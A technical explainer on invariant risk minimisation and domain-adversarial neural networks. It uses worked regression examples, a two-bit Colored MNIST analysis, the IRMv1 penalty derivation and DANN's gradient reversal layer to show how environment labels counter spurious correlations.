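# Invariant risk minimisation and domain-adversarial neural networks: two ways of using environment labels against spurious correlations

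## What problem are IRM and DANN meant to solve?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) are two methods for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources. Both require a label on each training example that records which source it came from, and both use that label to keep the model from relying on patterns that hold only in the training data. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues presented DANN in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). IRM has proved hard to apply to large models. Bottou acknowledged in a note on his website, last edited in April 2022, that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem".

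The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can score well by separating green scenes from beige ones. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and grass appears behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but unlike the shape of a cow, it varies between them. Arjovsky and colleagues take this variation as the sign that a model should ignore the grass.

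The example of the cow on the beach comes from a test in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The researchers gave photographs to a commercial image-tagging service, which identified a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but returned only labels such as "water" and "beach" for a cow by the sea. They then measured the effect using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A network trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. The mix of species was similar, so differences in species probably do not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the other locations. The background is therefore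 only part of the problem; lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

Larger and more varied training data have not removed such errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 cases in which a misleading detail makes vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) answer wrongly, such as an umbrella that prompts the answer "rainy" under a sunny sky. For each case they generated ten images containing the detail. The best of 15 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 51% of the questions about these images correctly, compared with 82% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Selection explains part of that gap, because the researchers started with GPT-4o's mistakes and kept a case only if the detail lowered the accuracy of at least one of three strong models by 30 percentage points or more, although o4-mini was not one of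 the three. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, a preprint from August 2026, still names the pairing of objects with familiar backgrounds as an important reason why such models report objects that are not in the picture.

### Environments, shortcuts and the worst case

An environment, or domain, is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. It can be a country, a hospital, a camera or a year. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training environments, but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment of interest. In animal photos, grass is a spurious feature, while the animal's shape should be invariant.

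Statisticians use the word "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper, gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the moon accounts for both. Changing the tide would not change the light, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But it is stable and a forecaster could use it, so it counts as invariant under the definition based on stability.

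Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the examples from all environments and picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. Nothing in this sum depends on where an example came from. Common practice goes further and shuffles the data before splitting them into training and test sets. The handwritten digits in the American NIST collection, for instance, came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST dataset mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, shuffling is the experimenter's doing and has no counterpart in nature. It makes the test easier and discards the record of what varied from writer to writer.

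Their own target is stricter than average loss. Write R_e(f) for the expected loss of f in environment e. The worst-case risk, also called out-of-distribution risk, is

R_OOD(f) = max over e in E_all of R_e(f),

where E_all contains every environment of interest, including those that supplied no data. A small regression problem shows how far apart the two targets can lie. Let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ an effect of it:

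- X₁ is Gaussian with variance σ²
- Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ²
- X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1

A least-squares regression of Y on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, X₂ receives weights of about 0.91 and 0.95, so the prediction depends almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. If E_all includes environments where somebody sets X₂ to an arbitrary value, such as a million, any rule that gives X₂ some weight can be wrong by any amount. Predicting Y by X₁ alone is then the only rule with a finite worst-case risk.

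Minimising the worst risk over the training environments would still put a large weight on X₂ in this example. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses, and a model fitted to any mixture of the two environments relies heavily on X₂. Any conclusion about environments without data requires the assumption that some relation carries over from the training environments.

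The assumption behind IRM comes from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a procedure for finding the direct causes of a variable Y. It relies on the fact that interfering with variables other than Y does not change the distribution of Y given all its direct causes. For each subset of the candidate variables, the procedure tests whether one regression, with one distribution of errors, fits every environment. The variables common to all the subsets that pass are, with high probability, direct causes of Y. The environments have to differ, because if they are identical and the data are Gaussian, every subset passes, no variable is common to all of them, and the procedure identifies no cause. The procedure also needs meaningful variables to choose among, whereas a photograph supplies only pixels. The number of subsets grows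 exponentially with the number of variables, and the test on the errors fails when the noise in Y differs between environments, as it does in the regression above. IRM keeps the principle but searches for a representation, meaning a function from the raw input to features, on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment.

### Adaptation and generalisation

DANN and IRM started from different situations. Ganin and colleagues worked on domain adaptation, in which the learner has labelled examples from a source environment and unlabelled examples from the target environment, where the model will be used. For example, a company might have film reviews labelled as positive or negative and want to classify its many unlabelled book reviews. Similarly, the source might be labelled computer-generated images and the target unlabelled real photographs. The environment labels require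 no extra work, since it is already known which environment each example came from. DANN aims for low error on that one target by training features from which a second classifier cannot distinguish source from target.

IRM belongs to domain generalisation, in which the learner has labelled data from several environments but no data from the test environment. According to Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Blanchard and colleagues first formulated this problem in 2011 for a medical task, the automatic sorting of cell measurements. Zhu and colleagues distinguish it from domain adaptation by its goal, which is a low expected error on a new environment drawn at random rather than a low error on one fixed environment. The worst-case risk in the IRM paper is more demanding than this average, because a high error in a single environment is enough to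 make it high.

Researchers have since applied DANN to the second situation, where the target plays no part in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) includes it among the methods compared in that situation, with the features trained to look alike across the training environments. One has to hope that these features will also look alike in an unknown environment. Beery and colleagues had earlier tried an adversarial method of this type, adapted to many locations, on their camera-trap pictures and reported no improvement over ordinary training.

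### Colored MNIST

Photographs make it hard to know which features a model uses. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built a dataset with one known shortcut, Colored MNIST, out of the greyscale digits of MNIST. The construction takes three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to obtain the final label.
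3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

After the second step, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The third step makes colour a better guide than shape in the training environments but a very poor one in the test environment. With ERM, Arjovsky and colleagues obtained a network that was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment, where random guessing would give 50%. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing.

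Colored MNIST differs from most benchmarks because its environments change how likely an image is to have a given label. A red 3, for example, is more likely to have one label in training and the other at test. In the other six datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use, the environment changes how the images look (photographs or sketches, for example) but probably doesn't change the correct label of a given image.

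Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, strip the dataset down to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit X₁ equals Y except for a 25% chance of a flip, and the colour bit X₂ equals Y except for a 20%, 10% or 90% chance of a flip, depending on the environment. The flips are independent, so four products give the share of each case, with the two training environments in equal parts:

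| Which bits match the label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Digit only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

In training, colour matches the label in 63.75% + 21.25% = 85% of cases and the digit in 75%. The most accurate rule always follows colour, even when the digit is also known, because when the two disagree colour is right almost twice as often (21.25% of all cases against 11.25%). At test, that rule is right in only 10% of cases, while the digit is still right in 75%. Reweighting the training environments does not stop ERM from relying on colour, since colour is at least 80% accurate in each of them.

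A predictor trained with squared loss gives graded answers, which show the same preference. Kamath and colleagues calculate that ERM predicts 0.89 when the digit and colour bits are both +1, but −0.31 when the colour bit changes to −1. Its loss in the test environment is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for a predictor that uses only the digit and 0.5 for one that always answers 0. The real network's 17.1% accuracy is slightly better than the 10% of a pure colour rule, so the network presumably made some use of shape.

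Pooling environments removes information that can distinguish an invariant feature from a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, the digit matches the label 75% of the time in both training environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe a second case in which colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the digit matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If the two environments are pooled in equal parts, both cases yield the same four percentages in the table's training column, yet in the second case colour is the invariant feature and the digit is the shortcut. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for a pooled distribution of this kind, there is always another process that produces the same data with a different set of invariant features. More pooled data cannot show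 which process produced it, so a learner needs either environment labels or some further assumption.

They also built the second world as a dataset called MCOLOR, with a test environment in which the digit matches the label only 10% of the time. IRM, given the environment labels, reached a test accuracy of 66.4% on Colored MNIST and 84.7% on MCOLOR, close to the best the invariant feature allows in each. ERM scored 14.5% and 80.1%. It did well on MCOLOR because colour, the stronger signal in training, still predicted the label at test time. Lin and colleagues also ran a method called EIIL, which infers the environments from the errors of an ordinarily trained model. It scored 67.2% on Colored MNIST and 17.8% on MCOLOR, where it still relied on shape.

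## How does IRM use environment labels?

IRM uses the environment labels to compute a separate loss for each environment, and it looks for features on which one classifier achieves the lowest possible loss in every environment. In the cow and camel example, the animal's shape can meet this condition, but grass does not, because the best classifier relies on grass more heavily in the country where more cows stand on it.

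### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a predictor into a representation, written Φ, and a classifier w that turns its features into a prediction. They write the whole predictor as w∘Φ and call w a classifier even when the task is to predict a number. By their definition, Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if some classifier w is optimal in all of them at once:

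w ∈ arg min over w̄ of R_e(w̄∘Φ), for every environment e in the set.

R_e is the expected loss in environment e, and w̄ ranges over all allowed classifiers. To check a representation, one could freeze its features, train the best classifier separately for each environment, and see whether a single classifier would do as well as each of these in its own environment.

An equivalent condition uses averages. Under squared error, and under cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability), the best classifier predicts the average of Y for each value of the features. One classifier can therefore be optimal everywhere exactly when

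E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in any two environments, for every feature value h that occurs in both.

Arjovsky (2019) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that with discrete labels the whole distribution of Y given the features has to match across environments. The frequency of the features can still differ, so one environment may contain far more sevens than another, as long as a seven has the same relation to the label in both.

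In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the digit satisfies the invariance condition and colour does not, because only the digit is equally reliable in both training environments. A representation that keeps both bits also fails, because when both are positive, the label is positive with probability 92.3% in one environment and 96.4% in the other. A representation that discards both bits passes, since the label is positive half the time in both environments, but it is useless for prediction, so invariance has to be combined with low loss.

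A simple bound in Arjovsky's thesis shows why it is useful to combine invariance with low training loss. Suppose the distribution of Y given the features differs by at most δ between any two environments of interest, where δ is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Suppose also that the loss never exceeds C and that the average training loss is at most ε for every feature value. The expected loss in any environment of interest is then at most ε + Cδ. However, IRM can enforce invariance only in the training environments, so the bound applies to a new environment only if the invariance extends to it.

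The regression problem in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂ shows the same pattern with numbers instead of classes. Only the regression on X₁ alone keeps its weight from one training environment to the other:

| Variables used to predict Y | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The weights in the last row follow from how X₂ is generated. Once X₁ is known, the only uncertain part of Y is its noise, and the difference X₂ − X₁ equals that noise plus an error of variance 1. The best estimate of the noise is σ²/(σ² + 1) times this difference. As σ² grows, the error becomes smaller relative to the noise, and the weight on X₂ approaches 1.

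### The two-level problem

IRM asks for the lowest total training loss among the predictors that satisfy the definition:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ arg min over w̄ of R_e(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The sum runs over the training environments. The constraints are hard to enforce because each contains its own optimisation problem. Whenever training changes Φ slightly, the best classifier for each environment changes too, so an exact method would have to find all of these classifiers again before checking whether the new Φ satisfies the constraints.

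Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, write the constraint as the inequalities R_e(w∘Φ) ≤ R_e(w̄∘Φ) for every environment e and every allowed classifier w̄. This form shows that the solution depends on which representations and classifiers are allowed. Arjovsky and colleagues give an extreme case in which Y is the square of X, and X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. X determines Y completely, yet the only invariant linear rule is to predict zero, because X and its square are uncorrelated. A model flexible enough to compute the square avoids this problem.

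### From a constraint to a penalty

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs a single smooth quantity to reduce. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

Σ [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)].

D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy. The rest of the derivation is about finding a D that gradient descent can minimise.

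The obvious choice is the distance between w and the best classifier for the environment. When w is linear and the loss is squared error, least squares gives the best classifier directly:

w_e = (E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ(X)Y],

and the penalty would be ‖w − w_e‖². Arjovsky and colleagues show on the regression problem why this fails. They take a representation that leaves X₁ unchanged and multiplies X₂ by a number c, and they fix w at (1, 0), which uses only the first feature. The right value of c is zero, which removes X₂ from the representation.

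For any other c, least squares compensates for the scaling, so if X₂ shrinks by a factor of ten, its weight grows by a factor of ten. With σ² = 10, the best classifier is (0.091, 0.909/c). The penalty is its squared distance from (1, 0), which is about 1.65 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and 8,265 at c = 0.01, but zero at exactly c = 0. Because the penalty rises without limit as c approaches zero, gradient descent would move away from the right answer. The penalty falls as c grows. Arjovsky and colleagues write that it approaches zero, although for this w the formula levels off at 0.83. They also tried strong regularisation of the least-squares problem, which did not remove the difficulty.

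The trouble comes from the matrix inverse in w_e. Multiplying through by the matrix gives the normal equations, which hold exactly when w minimises the squared error. The new penalty measures by how much w violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖².

This penalty is zero if and only if w is optimal in environment e, and computing it requires no matrix inverse. In the regression problem it is c²σ⁴, which equals 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other. Both are smooth and smallest at c = 0.

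Training can still make the penalty D_lin arbitrarily small without making the features any more invariant. If Φ shrinks to a hundredth of its size and w grows a hundredfold, every prediction stays the same, but D_lin falls by a factor of 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w in advance. In principle, this loses no generality, because an invertible change to the features can offset any change from one non-zero linear classifier to another. Training then has to find a representation for which the fixed w is optimal in every environment. As λ grows without limit, the solutions tend to those of the original constrained problem with a linear classifier.

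### Why the classifier can be the number 1

If any non-zero w will do, then (1, 0, …, 0) will do, and this classifier ignores every feature except the first. It seems odd that a single feature should be enough. Theorem 4 in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues explains why it is, for linear predictors. Let v be the vector of weights that a linear predictor places on the inputs, so that v = Φᵀw with Φ a matrix, and let each R_e be convex and differentiable. Then v can be split into a representation Φ and a classifier w that is optimal in every environment if and only if

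vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every environment e.

To prove this, suppose w is optimal in environment e. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is then zero, which means Φ∇R_e(v) = 0. Multiplying by wᵀ gives wᵀΦ∇R_e(v) = vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0. Conversely, if the condition holds, every gradient is perpendicular to v, so we can choose a Φ that keeps the direction of v and discards the directions of the gradients. The simplest such Φ has v as its only row, and its classifier is the number 1.

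The product vᵀ∇R_e(v) is also the rate at which the loss in environment e changes as a multiplier on every prediction increases from 1. The theorem thus reduces the test for invariance to whether scaling the predictions up or down would lower the loss in any environment. In the lecture slides *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, Bottou describes the multiplier as the network's last layer, frozen at a value of 1 that no environment would benefit from changing.

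Replacing the linear predictor with a neural network gives the practical method, IRMv1:

minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖²] over Φ.

Φ is now the entire network, including its last layer, and w is a fixed dummy multiplier. For squared error, the new penalty equals D_lin up to a constant factor, but the formula also applies to cross-entropy and other convex losses. If the network has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them.

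The regression problem is small enough to solve by hand, and the following algebra goes a little beyond the paper. A predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the loss

R_e(a, b) = σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

Multiplying a and b by w, differentiating and setting w = 1 shows that the penalty is zero when

σ²[(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] = b².

For one environment, this equation describes an ellipse, so infinitely many predictors satisfy it. With two environments, the same a and b must satisfy it for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. This requires b = 0 and a(1 − a) = 0, which leaves only the predictor that always predicts zero and the one that uses X₁ as its prediction of Y. The second has the lower loss, by σ² in each environment, so the loss term in IRMv1 selects it.

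With more inputs the ellipses become ellipsoids, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that their intersection can consist of several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. The problem is therefore non-convex, and the result of training depends on the starting point. Sampling error adds another difficulty. Bottou solved a version of the same regression numerically with 10,000 examples from each of two environments and found weights of (0.918, 0.032) and (1.191, −0.087), on either side of the exact solution (1, 0). This is probably because the two ellipses touch without crossing at (1, 0), so a small error in either can replace that point with two crossings.

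The formula for R_e also shows how IRM differs from minimising the worst training loss, which amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training losses with no negative weights. Subtracting the loss at σ² = 20 from twice the loss at σ² = 10 cancels the terms in σ² and leaves b², which is smallest when the predictor ignores X₂. No average with positive weights cancels those terms. Bottou uses search queries to explain why negative weights are useful in practice. Some queries become more popular from day to day while others decline. If the trend continues, no weighted average of the days already recorded will match next week's mix of queries unless some of the weights are negative.

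### What the single multiplier leaves out

If the loss is convex in w, a zero gradient guarantees that w is optimal. Arjovsky's thesis notes that the loss is convex for a linear classifier under squared error or cross-entropy. For a classifier that is itself a neural network, the gradient can also vanish at a saddle point, where better classifiers exist nearby. The thesis calls enforcing invariance for such classifiers an open research problem. Even with linear classifiers, the penalty is zero for a network whose output is always zero, so only the loss term discourages that solution.

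Restricting the classifier to be linear also has some benefit. The condition on E[Y | Φ(X)] compares environments only at feature values that occur in both, so if two countries have no feature values in common, any features satisfy it. A linear classifier fitted in one country makes predictions for all values, so the countries can still be compared, provided the true relation is close to linear.

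Ahuja and colleagues proposed a way to train without the gradient penalty. They give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the loss in its own environment. Ideally, training ends at a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone could not lower the loss in its environment. Changing one classifier can shift the average to any other allowed classifier, so at equilibrium the average must be optimal in every environment. They prove that the equilibria and the invariant predictors coincide if sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. This condition holds for linear classifiers and for networks of any depth built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. On several datasets, they reported accuracy similar to or better than that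 of IRMv1, with much less variation between runs.

### Where the labels enter the code

The appendix to the IRM paper contains a program of about 40 lines that applies IRMv1 to a regression of this kind. It stores the data as a list with one entry per environment, and that list is the only place where the environment labels appear. Each training step does the following:

1. For each environment, shuffle its examples and compute the error on every one of them, with the predictions multiplied by a dummy parameter equal to 1.
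2. Split these errors into two halves, differentiate the mean of each half with respect to the dummy parameter, and multiply the two derivatives. The product is the environment's penalty.
3. Add up the mean errors and the penalties over the environments, and update the weights of Φ. The dummy parameter stays at 1.

The split into halves corrects a bias. Squaring a noisy estimate gives a result that is too large on average, by the variance of the noise, whereas multiplying two independent estimates gives the right average. The program shuffles examples only within each environment.

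The model never receives the environment label as an input, so it can make predictions in a new environment without one. The labels affect training only through the penalty, because minimising the sum of the mean errors is ordinary training with equal weight for each environment. The program multiplies the errors by 0.00001 and the penalties by 1, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000.

### The penalty on two-bit Colored MNIST

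Why λ has to be large becomes clear from a calculation on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The arithmetic here is not in the IRM paper. Suppose a predictor uses one bit and outputs a logit of +a or −a, depending on the bit. A logit is a score that the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), converts into a probability. If the bit matches the label with probability q, the expected cross-entropy with the dummy multiplier w is

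q · log(1 + e^(−wa)) + (1 − q) · log(1 + e^(wa)),

and its derivative at w = 1 is

a · (sigmoid(a) − q).

The derivative is zero when the predictor's confidence, sigmoid(a), equals its share of correct answers, q. The penalty checks for this match in each environment separately.

A colour predictor trained on the pooled data has a confidence of 85% (a = 1.735), midway between colour's reliability in the two training environments. It is overconfident where colour is less reliable, so its derivative there is 1.735 × 0.05 = +0.087. Where colour is more reliable, it is underconfident and its derivative is −0.087. A digit predictor's confidence of 75% (a = 1.099) is correct in both environments, so its derivative is zero.

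Ordinary training would use neither bit alone. The predictor with the lowest pooled loss adds the two logits, and its derivatives are +0.058 and −0.058. The table gives the totals over the two training environments:

| Predictor | Total loss | Total squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.845 | 0.0150 |
| Digit only | 1.125 | 0 |
| Digit and colour | 0.709 | 0.0067 |

The digit predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the colour predictor once λ exceeds about 18.6, which is the difference in their losses (0.279) divided by the colour predictor's penalty (0.015). To have a lower objective than the predictor that uses both bits, it needs a λ above about 62. Neither figure is a threshold for actual training, because a real network can also learn many predictors in between. But a ten-point difference in the reliability of colour produces such a small penalty that λ has to be large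 for the penalty to outweigh the gain in accuracy from using colour.

Without environment labels, the data are pooled, and the colour predictor's derivatives of +0.087 and −0.087 cancel. Its penalty is then zero, so it has a lower objective than the digit predictor at every λ. In the test environment, where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the colour predictor's loss is 1.72, compared with 0.56 for the digit predictor.

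Training can become unstable if the penalty weight λ is large from the first step. According to notes in *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation on GitHub, the original code sets λ to zero for a few iterations, so the network starts as an ordinary ERM model, and then jumps straight to the high value for the rest of training.

### The first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on simulated regressions and on Colored MNIST. The regressions extended the problem with a cause and an effect, giving X₁ and X₂ ten dimensions each. There were eight variants, which differed in three respects:

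- whether a hidden variable influenced X₁, X₂ and Y
- whether the noise in Y or the noise in X₂ varied between environments
- whether the model received the variables themselves or a scrambled mixture of them

Each experiment used 1,000 samples from three training environments, one of which was also used to choose λ. IRM estimated the weights on the causal and non-causal variables more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, mostly by orders of magnitude. It also did better than the procedure of Peters and colleagues, which tests subsets of variables. That procedure tended to reject most variables as direct causes, so it correctly gave little weight to Y's effects but missed much of the influence of Y's causes.

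For Colored MNIST, the researchers trained a small network ten times with each method. These were the results in 2019, in per cent, with standard deviations across the runs:

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

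IRM lost almost 17 points of accuracy in the training environments and gained about 50 in the test environment. The greyscale network is the fairest comparison because it cannot use colour, and IRM's test accuracy was about six points lower. IRM's accuracy also varied more between runs than that of the other methods. A predictor that ignored colour would be equally accurate in all environments apart from sampling error, so the drop from 70.8% in training to 66.9% in testing suggests that the IRM network still used colour to some extent.

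Arjovsky and colleagues checked whether the predictor was invariant by plotting how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output, separately for each environment. The curves would coincide for a perfectly invariant predictor. The IRM curves lay much closer together than the ERM curves but separated at extreme outputs. They suspected that too few examples fell there for training to detect small differences between the environments. Some of the curves also had shapes that no linear classifier could match, which suggests that using a single multiplier has limits.

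Bottou's slides give the same figures for IRM but different ones for ERM, 84.3% in the training environments and 10.1% in the test environment. These are very close to the 85% and 10% that a rule using only colour would achieve. The paper's ERM network reached 87.4% in training, which is higher than any rule based on digit and colour can be expected to reach, so it had probably memorised some of the randomly flipped labels in its training images.

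Memorisation is a more serious problem for IRM. A network that fits every training label with near certainty has almost no loss left in any environment, so the gradients in the penalty vanish too, whichever features the network uses. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) presents a theoretical analysis in which IRM turns into ERM when the model overfits. In the paper's experiments, a slightly larger network or a smaller training set was enough to make IRM's results much worse.

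## How does DANN use environment labels?

DANN trains a second classifier to predict the environment label from the network's features, and it trains the features to make that prediction fail. If the features look the same in the source and target environments, a classifier that works on the source should also work on the target. This reasoning is based on a theorem about how much a classifier's error can grow between two environments. DANN compares only features across environments, so it can use target data without class labels, whereas IRM compares losses and needs class labels in every environment.

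### A bound on the target error

Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed the theorem in papers from 2006 and 2010. It concerns a set H of allowed classifiers that choose between two classes. For every classifier h in H,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + β.

The first two terms are the shares of wrong answers in the target environment T and the source environment S. The joint error β is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. The divergence d measures how differently the inputs are distributed:

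d(S, T) = 2 · max over h₁ and h₂ in H of |Pr_S[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] − Pr_T[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)]|.

It looks for the two classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between the environments, and it lies between 0 and 2.

Disagreement matters because the proof compares h with h*, the classifier with the lowest joint error. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½ d. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

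With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.2 and a joint error β of 4%, the target error is at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%. With a divergence of 1, the bound rises to 59%, which is too loose to be useful. Source labels are enough to estimate the source error, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence, but estimating β requires target labels. DANN reduces the source error and the divergence, and relies on β being small.

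### Measuring divergence with a classifier

Ben-David and colleagues also proposed a practical estimate of the divergence. Mark each source example 0 and each target example 1, train a classifier to tell them apart, and measure its error ε on examples it has not seen. The estimate is

2(1 − 2ε).

If the classifier does no better than guessing (ε = 50%), the estimate is 0. An error of 10% gives 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives 2.

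The estimate is too low if the domain classifier is too simple to find the differences that matter. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the first paper on the method, Ganin and Lempitsky therefore assume a domain classifier rich enough to detect where any two label predictors disagree. They suggest building it from two copies of the label predictor and a small network that compares their outputs. Their experiments used ordinary small networks instead, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

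A method can do well on the target without a low divergence. Ganin and colleagues measured the divergence on Amazon product reviews and found that it was lower for DANN's features than for the raw data or the features of an ordinary network. But another method, which learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs, raised the divergence above that of the raw data and still improved accuracy on the target. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the error.

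A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes fixed inputs, but DANN applies it to features that change during training. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, point out that β can grow as a result. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in both environments, and the network gives source cows the same features as target camels, and source camels the same features as target cows. The source error and the divergence can then both be zero while every prediction in the target is wrong.

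Matching features can also cause errors when class frequencies differ between environments. Suppose half the source animals but 90% of the target animals are cows. If the features match perfectly, a predictor that uses them predicts "cow" equally often in both environments. If it makes no errors in the source, it predicts "cow" for only half the target animals, so it is wrong on at least 40% of them. Sicilia and colleagues cite a general version of this result by Zhao and colleagues, and a later variant of DANN that reweights examples to correct for different class frequencies.

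### Three networks and one objective

DANN has three parts. The feature extractor, with parameters θ_f, turns an input into features. The label predictor, with parameters θ_y, turns the features into a class. The domain classifier, with parameters θ_d, uses the same features to predict the environment. Write L_y for the loss of the label predictor on one example and L_d for the loss of the domain classifier. The objective of Ganin and colleagues is

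E = mean of L_y over source examples − α · (mean of L_d over source examples + mean of L_d over target examples).

The reversal strength α sets how much weight training gives to making features similar across environments, relative to accuracy. The network is trained to reach a saddle point, where θ_f and θ_y minimise E while θ_d maximises it. Because L_d enters E with a minus sign, maximising E over θ_d makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, while minimising E over θ_f favours features that make the classifier inaccurate.

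With a learning rate μ, Ganin and Lempitsky's three update rules are:

- θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − α ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
- θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The minus sign before α in the first rule is the only difference from ordinary training with two tasks. With a plus sign, the network would learn features that make the environments easier to distinguish.

Standard software minimises a single loss, so it cannot apply these rules directly. DANN solves this by placing a gradient reversal layer, which has no learned parameters, between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −α in the backward pass. A standard optimiser can then apply the rules by minimising L_y + L_d.

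### One mini-batch

In the image experiments, each training step used 128 images, half from the source and half from the target. The forward pass goes as follows:

1. The feature extractor computes features for all 128 images.
2. The label predictor classifies the 64 source images, and their class labels give L_y.
3. The features of all 128 images pass through the reversal layer to the domain classifier, and the environment labels give L_d.

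In the backward pass, the gradient of L_y updates the label predictor and continues into the feature extractor. The gradient of L_d updates the domain classifier as usual, then changes sign at the reversal layer before reaching the feature extractor, where it is added to the gradient of L_y. The target images influence the features only through L_d.

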